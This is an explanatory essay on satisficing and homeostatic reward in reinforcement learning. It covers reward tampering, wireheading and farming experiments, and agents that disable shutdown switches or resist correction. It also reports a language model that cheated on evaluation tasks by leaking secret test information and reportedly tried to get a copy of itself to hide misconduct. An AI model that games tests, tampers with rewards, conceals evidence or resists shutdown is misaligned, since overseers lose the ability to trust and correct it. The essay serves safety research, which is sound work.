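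Suppose an agent with an aspiration of 0.5 has tried one option 20 times and another 5 times, so their shares of the trials are 0.8 and 0.2. If both have averaged 0.4, each falls short by 0.1, and multiplying by the shares gives values of −0.08 and −0.02. The agent picks the option it has tried less because that shortfall counts for less. If both have averaged 0.6, the values are +0.08 and +0.02, and the agent picks the option it has tried more. It explores until an option is good enough, then sticks with what it knows, much like the bird with its two feeding sites.

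Shinriki and colleagues simulated an agent whose aspiration no option could meet. The agent chose among eight options that paid either 1 or 0, each with a randomly drawn chance of paying, and its aspiration was set to 1. In results averaged over 1,000 runs, exploration never settled down, and the agent's losses compared with always choosing the best option kept growing at a steady rate.

For example, suppose two options yield 0.9 and 0.6 on average, falling short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.4. The agent keeps shifting towards the option with the smaller product of shortfall and share of choices. The products are equal when the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4. From then on, the agent chooses the worse option a fifth of the time, however clear the evidence is, and averages 0.06 less per choice than if it always chose the better one.

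Shinriki and colleagues also tested an agent that lowers an unattainable aspiration towards the best average it has observed, bringing it closer to that average as evidence builds up. This reduced the losses. In the two-option example, with an aspiration of 0.91, the better option falls short by 0.01 and the worse by 0.31, and the worse option's share falls to about 3 per cent.

An aspiration that the agent can't reach leaves it permanently dissatisfied, so a designer who sets the aspiration too high loses the benefit of satisficing. Lowering the aspiration to just above the best option makes the agent settle, but it settles on the best option it knows, as a maximiser would. The simulations don't test whether a satisficer is safer, because they measured success by how close the agent came to always choosing the best option. An aspiration that rises with success would remove the limit, because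 the agent would need more each time it got what it wanted.

### Never quite certain

The main objection to the hope is that an agent can always make its satisfaction more certain or more lasting. Suppose the fuel robot has a full tank but a 10 per cent chance of running out tomorrow. A depot would halve this risk, and each further depot would halve it again. After ten depots the risk is about 0.01 per cent, and an eleventh would still reduce it. Guarding the depots would also help, as would stopping anyone who might take them away or switch the robot off. So the robot may seek a great deal of other things even though it never seeks more than 10 units of fuel in its tank.

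The objection arises because reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected return, even when the reward has a limit. A ceiling on the score caps the value of any outcome without limiting how hard the agent works to reach it.

Needs that keep returning make the problem worse. An agent that has to deliver ten apples once can stop when it has delivered them. An animal will be hungry again tomorrow, so it has a stake in every future meal. The formula for the homeostatic return lets us estimate how large this stake is. Suppose an animal is fully fed, but there is a fixed chance each day that its food supply will fail for good, after which its drive rises to 1 and stays there. On this scale, a meal that takes a hungry animal from a drive of 1 to its set point earns a reward of 1. The expected losses are:

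| Daily risk that the supply fails | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is thus worth about 0.08 to the short-sighted animal and 0.41 to the far-sighted one. The far-sighted animal would give up a good part of a meal to secure its supply, even though it isn't hungry. People who have plenty to eat behave similarly when they save for retirement.

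### How far the replies go

One reply is that extra certainty soon stops being worth the effort. If the robot weighs the effort of building a depot equally with one percentage point of risk, it builds three, since the fourth would reduce the risk by only 0.6 points. If each depot takes a hundredth of that effort, it builds nine, which is still far from a takeover. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* includes the condition that the objective be easy to achieve for roughly this reason, since an agent that is already very likely to succeed has little left to gain. The reply works well when the risks are small and each precaution does less than the one before, but it is weaker when one large risk remains that only a drastic step would remove. If the main risk is that people will switch the robot off, depots won't help, and the easiest precaution may be to disable the switch.

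Giving a robot several needs, each with its own set point, should discourage it from obsessively securing one supply, because a robot that spends all its time on fuel will neglect its other needs. But money and control serve all its needs at once, so adding needs may make them more attractive. A designer could put a set point on the resources themselves, or give them diminishing returns, so that a large stockpile counts as a surplus too. This restrains the agent only in the kinds of resource the designer thought to measure.

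Aspiration-based designs answer the objection more directly because they can set a target for how certain the agent should be of success. SatisfIA points out that the probability of reaching an acceptable state is also an expected total, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A robot that aims for a 95 per cent chance of having enough fuel builds one depot, which raises that chance from 90 per cent to 95, and has no reason to build a second.

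This solution has problems. An exact target of 95 per cent would force a robot that could easily succeed every time to fail occasionally. If the designer accepts anything from 95 to 100 per cent, the robot is a satisficer again, and nothing rules out the plan with fifty depots. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. A robot that doesn't maximise anything could still hand the job to a system that does. SatisfIA acknowledges this risk but treats it as outside the scope of its work. The project also requires people to program the decision rule directly rather than let it emerge from training, so the solution doesn't apply to an agent that learns its behaviour from a satisfaction signal in the usual way.

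Whether the agent protects itself depends largely on how the designer scores being switched off. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is fully fed now, becomes hungry at the next step with a drive of 1, eats at the step after that, and keeps repeating this cycle. Its rewards are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, for a return of about −0.53. If switching it off ends the rewards, its return is 0, so the signal slightly favors being switched off. If the designer instead counts its need as unmet from then on, its return is −1, and it does better by resisting.

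The first scoring rule protects people only while the agent is fed, so it is less safe than it looks. If the same agent is hungry and about to eat, its rewards start with 1 and its return is about +0.53. It would lose that return if it were switched off, so it has a reason to resist until it has eaten. A fed agent that prefers to be switched off might also try to make that happen, which its owner wouldn't want.

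## Can an agent fill the signal without doing what it was for?

An agent can collect reward from a satisfaction signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. One way is *farming*, which means repeating an event in the world only for the reward each repetition brings. The bicycle agent that rode in circles was farming its reward for moving towards the goal. Another way is *wireheading*, which means changing the signal itself or the internal state it is computed from. If the battery robot received a fixed reward for each docking, it could farm by repeatedly driving off and docking again. It could wirehead by overwriting the memory that stores its charge level.

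### Where an agent can tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by where it happens. An agent tampers with the reward *function* if it changes the rule that turns information into a reward, or the human feedback that trains this rule. It tampers with the function's *input* if it leaves the rule alone but supplies it with false information. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to rewrite its own score. A self-driving car that learns to make its GPS show the destination, and then stops driving, has tampered only with the input.

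An agent can also get unintended reward because the designer chose a poor rule, even when the rule and the information fed into it both work as built. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and do not count it as reward tampering. Farming is a form of gaming.

Whether an agent is tampering with its signal depends on what the designer intended. A robot that has to keep its thermometer below 30 degrees may move into the shade or pack ice around the thermometer. Both actions lower the reading, but using the ice is tampering if the designer installed the thermometer to keep the whole robot from overheating.

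### Rats that worked for a current

The best-known biological precedent comes from Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds noticed a rat returning repeatedly to the spot where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters then built a device that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed a lever as often as 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest.

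In older studies, rats chose electrical brain stimulation over food even when this led to starvation. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the conclusion that stimulation overrides the need to eat. It describes rats that received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks, with only mild and temporary effects on their weight and appetite. But those rats didn't have to work for the stimulation, so they never had to choose between pressing a lever and eating.

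Unlike food, electrical stimulation of the brain rewards a rat without relieving any need, so the rat doesn't become full. Homeostatic reward seems better protected, because an agent can't relieve more drive than it started with.

### A button that resets the needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit keeps a learning agent on task, using two grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for success falls from nearly 1 for a quick finish to 0.1 at the time limit. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid.

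Metoyer gave the agent three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and stays between 0 and 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up clears the need to grasp, and opening a door clears the need to open. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent's reward is the task reward plus the decrease in drive.

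One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In the tampering runs, it sets all three needs to zero, so taking it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75. This is input tampering, because the agent resets the state from which the reward is calculated but leaves the reward rule unchanged.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. Each run lasted 2 million steps, and Metoyer counted it as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time over the last tenth of training. "Normalisation" in the table means rescaling the learning signals in each small batch of experience to a common spread.

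| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. With the reset, they usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes. Their needs still stayed low, with an average drive of 0.02 to 0.04.

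These agents' policies stayed close to random. The agents learned roughly how often to press the button but little else, and they did not become obsessed with it as Olds's rats did with the lever. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.946. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without the reset. An agent choosing completely at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 or 10 per cent when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 or 27 per cent when their needs grew faster.

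### Solving the task still paid more

By the telescoping identity, no policy can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. The reset doesn't change this, because zero is one of the values that drive can take. An episode that ends without success earns no task reward, so it can return at most 0.75.

Solving the task gives a much higher return than this. Take a DoorKey layout with a 17-step solution, the median length, and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that presses the button once and then solves the task finishes on its 18th step. The task reward is 1 − 0.9 × 18/640, or 0.975, which discounting reduces to 0.82. The button press adds 0.75, so the total is about 1.57, minus a tiny penalty for needs that grow on the way.

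Metoyer replayed routes like this on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates in the table, the best route on every layout returned at least 1.46, while the trained DoorKey agents got about 0.7. On a simplified grid, the best possible policy pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task. Its return was only 0.01 or 0.05 higher than if it had never pressed, depending on how fast the needs grew. So solving the task scored higher under the objective, but the learner didn't discover this. Metoyer made the layout check after the experiments, and the check assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, which the PPO agents couldn't.

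The conclusion also depends on there being a separate task reward. If the needs were the agent's only source of reward, pressing the button at every step would earn exactly 0.75, and no other policy could do better, because the cap limits the reward for genuine relief as much as the reward for wireheading. The agent would then have no reason ever to open the door.

### Why the learner may have failed

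Metoyer offered an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the button about once every seven steps, so it soon relieves its needs by accident. If we ignore the slow growth of the needs, its first press is worth about 0.71 on average after discounting, or 94 per cent of the cap. The agent can gain little more from its needs except by timing its presses better. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

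The reset also removes the guidance the needs would otherwise give. Picking up the key brings a large reward when the need to grasp is high, but hardly any just after a reset.

The training logs are consistent with this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, and the median first success came after about 27,000 steps. But in most of the 77 runs where the agent reached the goal and later failed, it had stumbled on the goal without learning how to get there. It had partly learned the task before getting worse in only 7 of them.

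### Worse than no signal, until pressing has a price

With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with resettable needs solved it in 1 of 20. Agents with the same needs but no reset solved it in all 20. A satisfaction signal that the agent could fill for itself was therefore worse than no satisfaction signal. With normalisation off, the task-reward-only agents and the agents with resettable needs both failed every run, so that comparison is uninformative.

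Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, with normalisation on and needs growing by 1/160 per step.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 per cent |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 per cent |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 per cent |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 per cent |

A rough calculation suggests why the results change so sharply between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. Over a full episode, a random agent would lose about 0.14 in discounted penalties at the lower setting, much less than the 0.71 it gains in relief. At the higher setting it would lose about 1.43, more than it could ever gain by relieving its needs, so it can no longer do well by pressing at random. Agents with the 0.1 penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a button.

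The remedy was easy, but Metoyer knew exactly which action to penalize. A designer can't penalize a shortcut that she hasn't thought of or can't detect.

### Farming the key

Some agents without the reset learned to drop the key and pick it up again. Each pick-up is rewarded because the need to grasp has grown in the meantime, but the agent has already been penalized by the same amount for that growth, so the cycle brings no net reward.

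Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it repeated paid events more than five times per episode and had not learned to solve the task. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster:

| Growth of each need per step | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

At a still faster rate of 1/20, the farming agents received a return of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs. Their needs to explore and to open stayed near the maximum while they handled the key, so farming was another failure of learning.

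Unlike the homeostatic reward, a fixed bonus for each event has no cap on its total. With normalisation off, agents farmed the fixed bonus in all 20 runs but never farmed the homeostatic reward. The agents with the fixed bonus picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned a reward of 77, far more than the task itself could give. The cap seems to help here because it removes the incentive to farm, leaving only the risk that an agent farms by mistake.

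In KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training. At the fastest growth rate, the median peak was 28 pick-ups per episode. Nearly all the agents later stopped, and every run solved the task.

### Failed predictions and limits

The needs did not make the agents better explorers. With only the need to explore, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs at the slowest growth rate and in none at 1/160. With a standard bonus for views rarely seen in that episode, they solved it in 17 of 20. Needs that grew back didn't speed up learning either. At a growth rate of 1/160, agents first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. Metoyer concludes that the apparent benefit of the needs came mainly from the rewards for the key and the door. The designer had put part of the solution into the signal, as with the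 light in the ten-step door example.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. Another was that farming develops before an agent first finds the goal, but starting agents near the goal early in training did not reduce farming. Metoyer also expected agents to keep pressing under a penalty of 0.1 and to solve the task in only 3 of 20 runs. From the third round on, each prediction file has a digital fingerprint, so readers can check that it hasn't changed. They have to take Metoyer's word for the dates, because no outside service recorded them.

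This is a single-author study of one learning algorithm, PPO, on two small grids. PPO includes a bonus for varied behaviour, and Metoyer tried only one setting of it. The failing agents acted almost at random, so a smaller bonus might have changed the result. The software also missed door events during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the environment, with unknown effects on learning. The button was always within reach, which may not be true of a real robot's reward system.

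An earlier result gives some support. As Metoyer recounts, Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a television that showed unpredictable pictures and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still found the real reward. Curiosity has no cap like the one on homeostatic reward, so the two cases aren't quite alike.

### Would a planner want to wirehead?

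Metoyer's agents discovered the button by trying it. A planning agent might infer that such a button exists before ever pressing one, and whether it decides to press it depends on how it scores the plan.

A robot rewarded for having fuel might consider rewriting its reward code to return 100 at every step. If it scores this plan by the reward it would receive afterwards, the plan is probably its best option. The cap on homeostatic reward wouldn't help, because it follows from the formula the robot would replace. But if the robot scores the future with its present code, the plan scores badly, because the robot foresees an empty tank and no more effort to fill it.

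An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that agents sophisticated enough to understand wireheading will generally avoid it, because they will judge plans by their current values. It compares them to people who would refuse a machine that made them believe their families were happy, because they care about their families and not only about the belief. The essay calls this argument speculative, and human drug use is a possible counterexample.

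Everitt and colleagues express the difference as two sums. Here S_t is the state at a future time t, and R(S_t; Θ) is the reward that function Θ gives it:

standard agent: the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), using whichever function is in place at time t

current-function agent: the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), using the function in place at the time of planning, k

In one example, a designer wants a robot to bring diamonds to a goal area. The robot's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but visiting the user corrects it. The robot can also step on special squares that change the reward for rocks and diamonds.

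| How the robot plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| By its current function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, as if this function would guide all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor edits the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

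An agent with no interest in wireheading may therefore still resist having its mistakes corrected. The good behaviour in the last row also depends on assumptions, including the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions. If other people could read the function, the robot might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Both sums assume that the agent can use its reward function to evaluate an imagined future, which the planner Byrnes describes can't do. He distinguishes a strong wireheading drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, from a weak one, in which the agent likes more reward if nothing else is at stake. He expects such an agent to have at most the weak drive, as nearly all people do.

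Besides the lack of surprise in the example of the child and the sweets, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives two reasons why learning might credit the sweets rather than the reward signal. If learning gives credit to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the sight of the sweets is a better candidate because the reward signal comes too late. Learning may also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas, which would give a taste an advantage over the thought of "certain signals in my brain".

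These reasons are strongest for an agent that knows about wireheading but has never tried it. If it presses the button once by accident, it gets a large, unexpected reward, and the process that edits its desires should then make pressing attractive. Olds's rats and Metoyer's agents both had this kind of experience. A planner that wants to keep its present desires would have good reason to avoid the button, as a person might refuse to try heroin.

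Byrnes leaves the question open. He thinks it unwise to control a robot with a literal reward button, but he doubts that the robot would necessarily want to grab the button. He suggests that designers could fix the desirability of reward at neutral if they could find the concept of reward inside the planner's model.

### Do explicit goals escape the problem?

A goal can refer to the world instead of a sensor reading. If the car that can fake its GPS position has the goal of being at the destination, and judges this by its own model of the world, faking the reading achieves nothing. The car remembers tampering with the GPS, so it still believes it is parked at the roadside. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of reward belief-based and credit the idea to Bill Hibbard.

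Protection against tampering depends on what the score is about and doesn't require an explicit goal. A designer could compute the battery robot's reward from the robot's beliefs about its charge, taking into account any tampering it remembers, and a full battery would still be only an implicit goal. Conversely, an explicit goal such as "make the gauge read full" would encourage tampering.

Errors in the agent's model can still make it fail. The robot with fixed coordinates drove to an empty corner because its belief about the charging station's location was outdated. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether it has completed the task, since otherwise its beliefs can't track success.

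The scoring rule also has to read those beliefs correctly. Suppose a model stores 90 per cent confidence that a door is locked as the pair (0.9, 0.1), but after further training stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged scoring rule would then reward the opposite of what the designer wanted. An agent might also exploit the rule by reaching beliefs that the rule misreads.

An agent with accurate beliefs may still satisfy the wording of a goal in a way the goal's author would reject. In June 2026, the AI testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs of software tasks given as written instructions (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another,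 the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR measures ability by a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
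| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The first treatment is its usual method. The cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

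In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the two examples are closer to gaming than to reward tampering, because the model looked for the answers and didn't change the scoring rule. The examples show that a written goal doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, but not that the wording was at fault. METR believes that both the model's tendencies and the exact instructions affect how often it cheats, so clearer instructions may reduce cheating without eliminating it.

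METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR warns that if a later model appears to cheat much less, it may only have become better at avoiding detection.

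## When should a designer use a satisfaction signal, an explicit goal, or both?

Neither a satisfaction signal nor an explicit goal guarantees the behaviour a designer wants, so the choice depends on the job and on the kind of explicit goal, such as a picture of the finished job, a formula or a page of instructions.

### Three ways to state a goal

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current state and a goal, and returns an action. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained simulated robot arms this way. They gave each agent one observation of the finished job, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and no reward. A network receives a state and action from the agent's own experience and learns to identify which of several possible later states followed. It learns which actions make a given state more likely, and the policy favours those that make the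 goal more likely.

A *reward machine* tracks the stage a task has reached. In an example from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), an agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. The machine moves to its next state each time the agent reaches the right object, and gives a reward of 1 at the end. Its states record the order of events, much as the painting robot's extra states recorded the colour of the left door.

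*Temporal logic* does similar work with formulas built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Such a formula is normally either true or false, which makes the reward sparse. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, instead give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest so far. Suppose a robot's task is "eventually at the dock, and always clear of the stairs":

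| Step | At the dock | Clear of the stairs | "Eventually at the dock" | "Always clear of the stairs" | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A true-or-false version would return 0 at all three steps, because the robot hasn't arrived yet. The graded version rewards the robot's progress, but only up to 0.7, since getting closer to the dock can't make up for having been near the stairs. If a formula concerns only safety, any violation fixes the value at zero or less for the rest of the episode.

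In Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments, graded formulas did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments. In some cases they also beat hand-written rewards. The method uses both an explicit goal and a graded signal, because it turns the first into the second. However, someone still has to write the function that converts the robot's state into a score, such as 0.9 at the dock.

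Written instructions to a language model leave more to interpretation. The *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and settles conflicts through a "chain of command". For example, if a developer tells a model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil, and the pupil asks for something that conflicts with the developer's instructions, the developer's message takes precedence, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*.

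The Model Spec opens with broad aims, such as preventing serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these are the company's aims, and that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI also trains its models on the Model Spec's principles, so a written goal can influence a model through training as well as through the text it reads.

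### Comparing the two

| | Satisfaction signal | Explicit goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which needs matter, their set points and their exchange rates | What the finished job looks like, or which rules it must meet |
| Cost of learning | Often low, because small improvements are informative | High if success is rare and the agent has no other guide; low if it can already plan or follow instructions |
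| Unforeseen situations | The agent can find new ways to meet its needs, if it keeps learning | The agent can find new means to the same end, if it can plan, but the description may no longer fit |
| Legibility to an overseer | The needs are readable, but the learned targets are not | The goal is readable, but whether the agent pursues it is not |
| Changing the goal | Often requires retraining | Often requires only a new input |
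| Typical failure | The agent finds an unintended source of reward | The agent meets the description but misses its purpose |

With a satisfaction signal, the designer doesn't need to know how or where the agent will meet its needs. The engineer who built the battery robot had to know what counts as a full battery, but not where the robot would charge it. With an explicit goal, the designer doesn't have to grade partial success. Liu and colleagues point out that a chemist can name the molecule she wants but may struggle to list easier molecules that would lead a learner towards it. Even a goal stated in plain words leaves the designer some work. In the discussion of his guide *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that a reward function has to be working code, whereas people usually describe the motives they want in words. Those words don't identify which part of the agent's learned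 model represents a human or a shutdown switch.

Graded signals usually reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn, but Liu and colleagues' robots are an exception. Random behaviour never solved any of the three robot-arm tasks in 600,000 attempts. Agents given a single goal first put the lid on a box after about 3,200 attempts, moved the block to its bin after 9,300 and inserted a peg after 15,900, averaged over five runs. They also outperformed a method that received dense rewards. The agents used a graded quantity, the network's estimate of how likely an action is to lead to the goal, but they learned it themselves. Liu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method explores so well, and thousands of failures are practical mainly in simulation. A language model may follow a new instruction at the first attempt, but only because its makers have already trained it.

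The example of the moved charging station suggests that a satisfaction signal works better in unforeseen situations, but the comparison is a little unfair because the failed robot's explicit goal specified a place. The goal "have a full battery" would still have worked after the move if the robot could plan. The signal also loses its advantage if the designer freezes the policy. Some mistakes do too much damage to be learned from, which is a stronger reason to prefer an explicit goal. A robot that learns about stairs only from the damage will fall down them at least once, whereas a designer can give it a rule against using them from the start.

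An overseer can read an explicit goal before the agent does anything. It is much harder to infer a signal from behaviour. An animal that avoids a pool may dislike water, or it may like water but believe that a crocodile lives there. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, make the general point that behaviour doesn't reveal values by itself, because it also depends on beliefs. The designer of a signal can at least record the agent's needs, but that record won't show, for example, that a robot has learned to head for a lamp. An agent with an explicit goal may not follow it, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. Even so, an overseer can test the agent's behaviour against a written goal.

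A designer can easily change an explicit goal by supplying a new picture or sentence, as long as the agent has learned enough to act on it. Some changes to a signal are just as easy. If the battery robot's policy takes the gap between its charge and its set point as an input, lowering the set point from 100 to 80 per cent will make it leave the dock earlier without retraining. But a new need, such as staying cool, requires new learning. An agent that plans may resist a change to either its explicit goal or its signal, for the reasons given by Byrnes and by Everitt and colleagues.

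An agent given a satisfaction signal typically fails by farming it, and a designer who monitors only the signal will think all is well. An agent given an explicit goal typically fails by satisfying only the goal's wording, so it still passes the stated test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's software tasks. In both cases, the designer needs a further check that the agent isn't trained to pass.

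A satisfaction signal suits work that never finishes, in changing surroundings, provided that sensors can measure the agent's needs and mistakes do little harm. An explicit goal suits a job whose end the designer can describe, or a limit that must hold before the agent has any experience. A household robot needs a satisfaction signal to keep its battery charged for years while people move the furniture, and an explicit goal of never using the stairs.

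### A signal that has to stay on

Once an agent has stopped learning, its designer can usually disconnect the reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show that this isn't always possible if the goal depends on the rewards the agent has already received.

Their example can be restated with food and water. An agent first receives 4 units of either food or water, chosen at random. It then fetches 4 units of whichever it chooses, and its score is the lower of its two totals. If the agent knows what it received, it fetches the other and always scores 4. Otherwise, it chooses wrongly half the time, scoring 0, and averages 2. The agent therefore needs a running total of its past rewards, so it has to keep receiving them after deployment, even though it has nothing more to learn.

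An agent in a video game needs no extra equipment to track its running total of rewards after training, because the game still keeps score. Tracking the total is more expensive for a physical robot, which may need special sensors. Engineers have used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to calculate rewards when training robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. After training, an ordinary robot can work with just its own camera, but one that needs its running total must take this equipment along and will lose track of the total if the equipment breaks. If the robot trained in a simulator, its reward may have depended on quantities that no real-world sensor can measure.

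Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. But the agent has to train with those predictions too. In the example, the model would predict the average of the two possible first rewards, 2 units of food and 2 of water. An agent trained only with the real rewards would never have seen this total and still couldn't tell which resource it lacked, so it would average only 2. Now suppose a third option was available from the start, which always leads to 3 units of each. An agent trained with the predictions would learn to take that option and score 3, a quarter less than with the real signal.

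The requirement doesn't apply when a state always comes with the same history, as it does in a fully predictable environment. It is also easy to meet for needs such as energy, because a fuel gauge keeps the running total, as an animal's water level does. The robot needs access to the gauge but not to the reward calculated from it. Explicit goals don't always avoid the problem. If a policy depends on which stage a reward machine has reached, the machine still has to recognise red triangles after deployment.

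### Preferences as expected observations

In *active inference*, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, the designer expresses an agent's preferences as expectations, giving higher probabilities to the observations the agent prefers. The agent then acts to minimise a quantity called free energy, which reduces the mismatch between these expectations and what it senses. Sennesh and Ramstead explain that free energy plays the same role as the reward function in model-based reinforcement learning.

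Suppose the battery robot "expects" a charged battery with a probability of 0.95 and a low battery with a probability of 0.05. A simple measure of mismatch is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.05 for the charged battery and 3.00 for the low one. Recharging reduces the mismatch by 2.94. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reduction would be only 0.41. The probabilities determine how much the robot prioritizes charging and aren't forecasts of how often the battery will be charged. They therefore implicitly set the relative weights of the robot's needs, which are explicit in a drive formula.

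This design is both explicit and graded, because the agent has a list of preferred observations and can score an imagined future against it. According to Sennesh and Ramstead, it also provides a principled balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows. However, an agent with preferences about raw sensor readings has an incentive to tamper with its sensors.

Sennesh and Ramstead go further and propose that artificial agents model how people's feelings arise from their bodily states, to help the agents work out what people value. They would start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which moves towards attractive chemicals and hardly learns associations over time, so its movements reflect its present signals. Its sensors respond to relative change, so a rise in concentration from 10 to 11 has the same effect as one from 100 to 110. They describe this as a first step, and it is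 still far from a model of human values.

### Rewards for thoughts

Almost all reward functions depend on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world, and Byrnes calls these "behaviourist". The care robot's ratings are an example, and the robot may learn from them only to avoid getting caught lying. Byrnes proposes instead rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. A curiosity bonus is a simple example, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

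Byrnes illustrates the idea with fear of spiders. The brain can have an inborn detector for a spider in view, but not for one behind you. If seeing the spider were the only unpleasant part, you would feel better as soon as you closed your eyes. Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor sits between the detector and the reward. It picks up the resemblance between seeing a spider and believing that one is nearby, and triggers a real penalty for the belief. Pride may work in a similar way, when a person gets a small, immediate reward from imagining an absent friend's approval.

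To build this into an artificial agent, a designer would need a way to read the agent's thoughts and feed the result into the reward. Byrnes offers ways of thinking about the problem but doesn't claim to have a finished design. A danger is that the agent could learn to think in ways the thought-reading system misses, just as it could learn to lie without getting caught.

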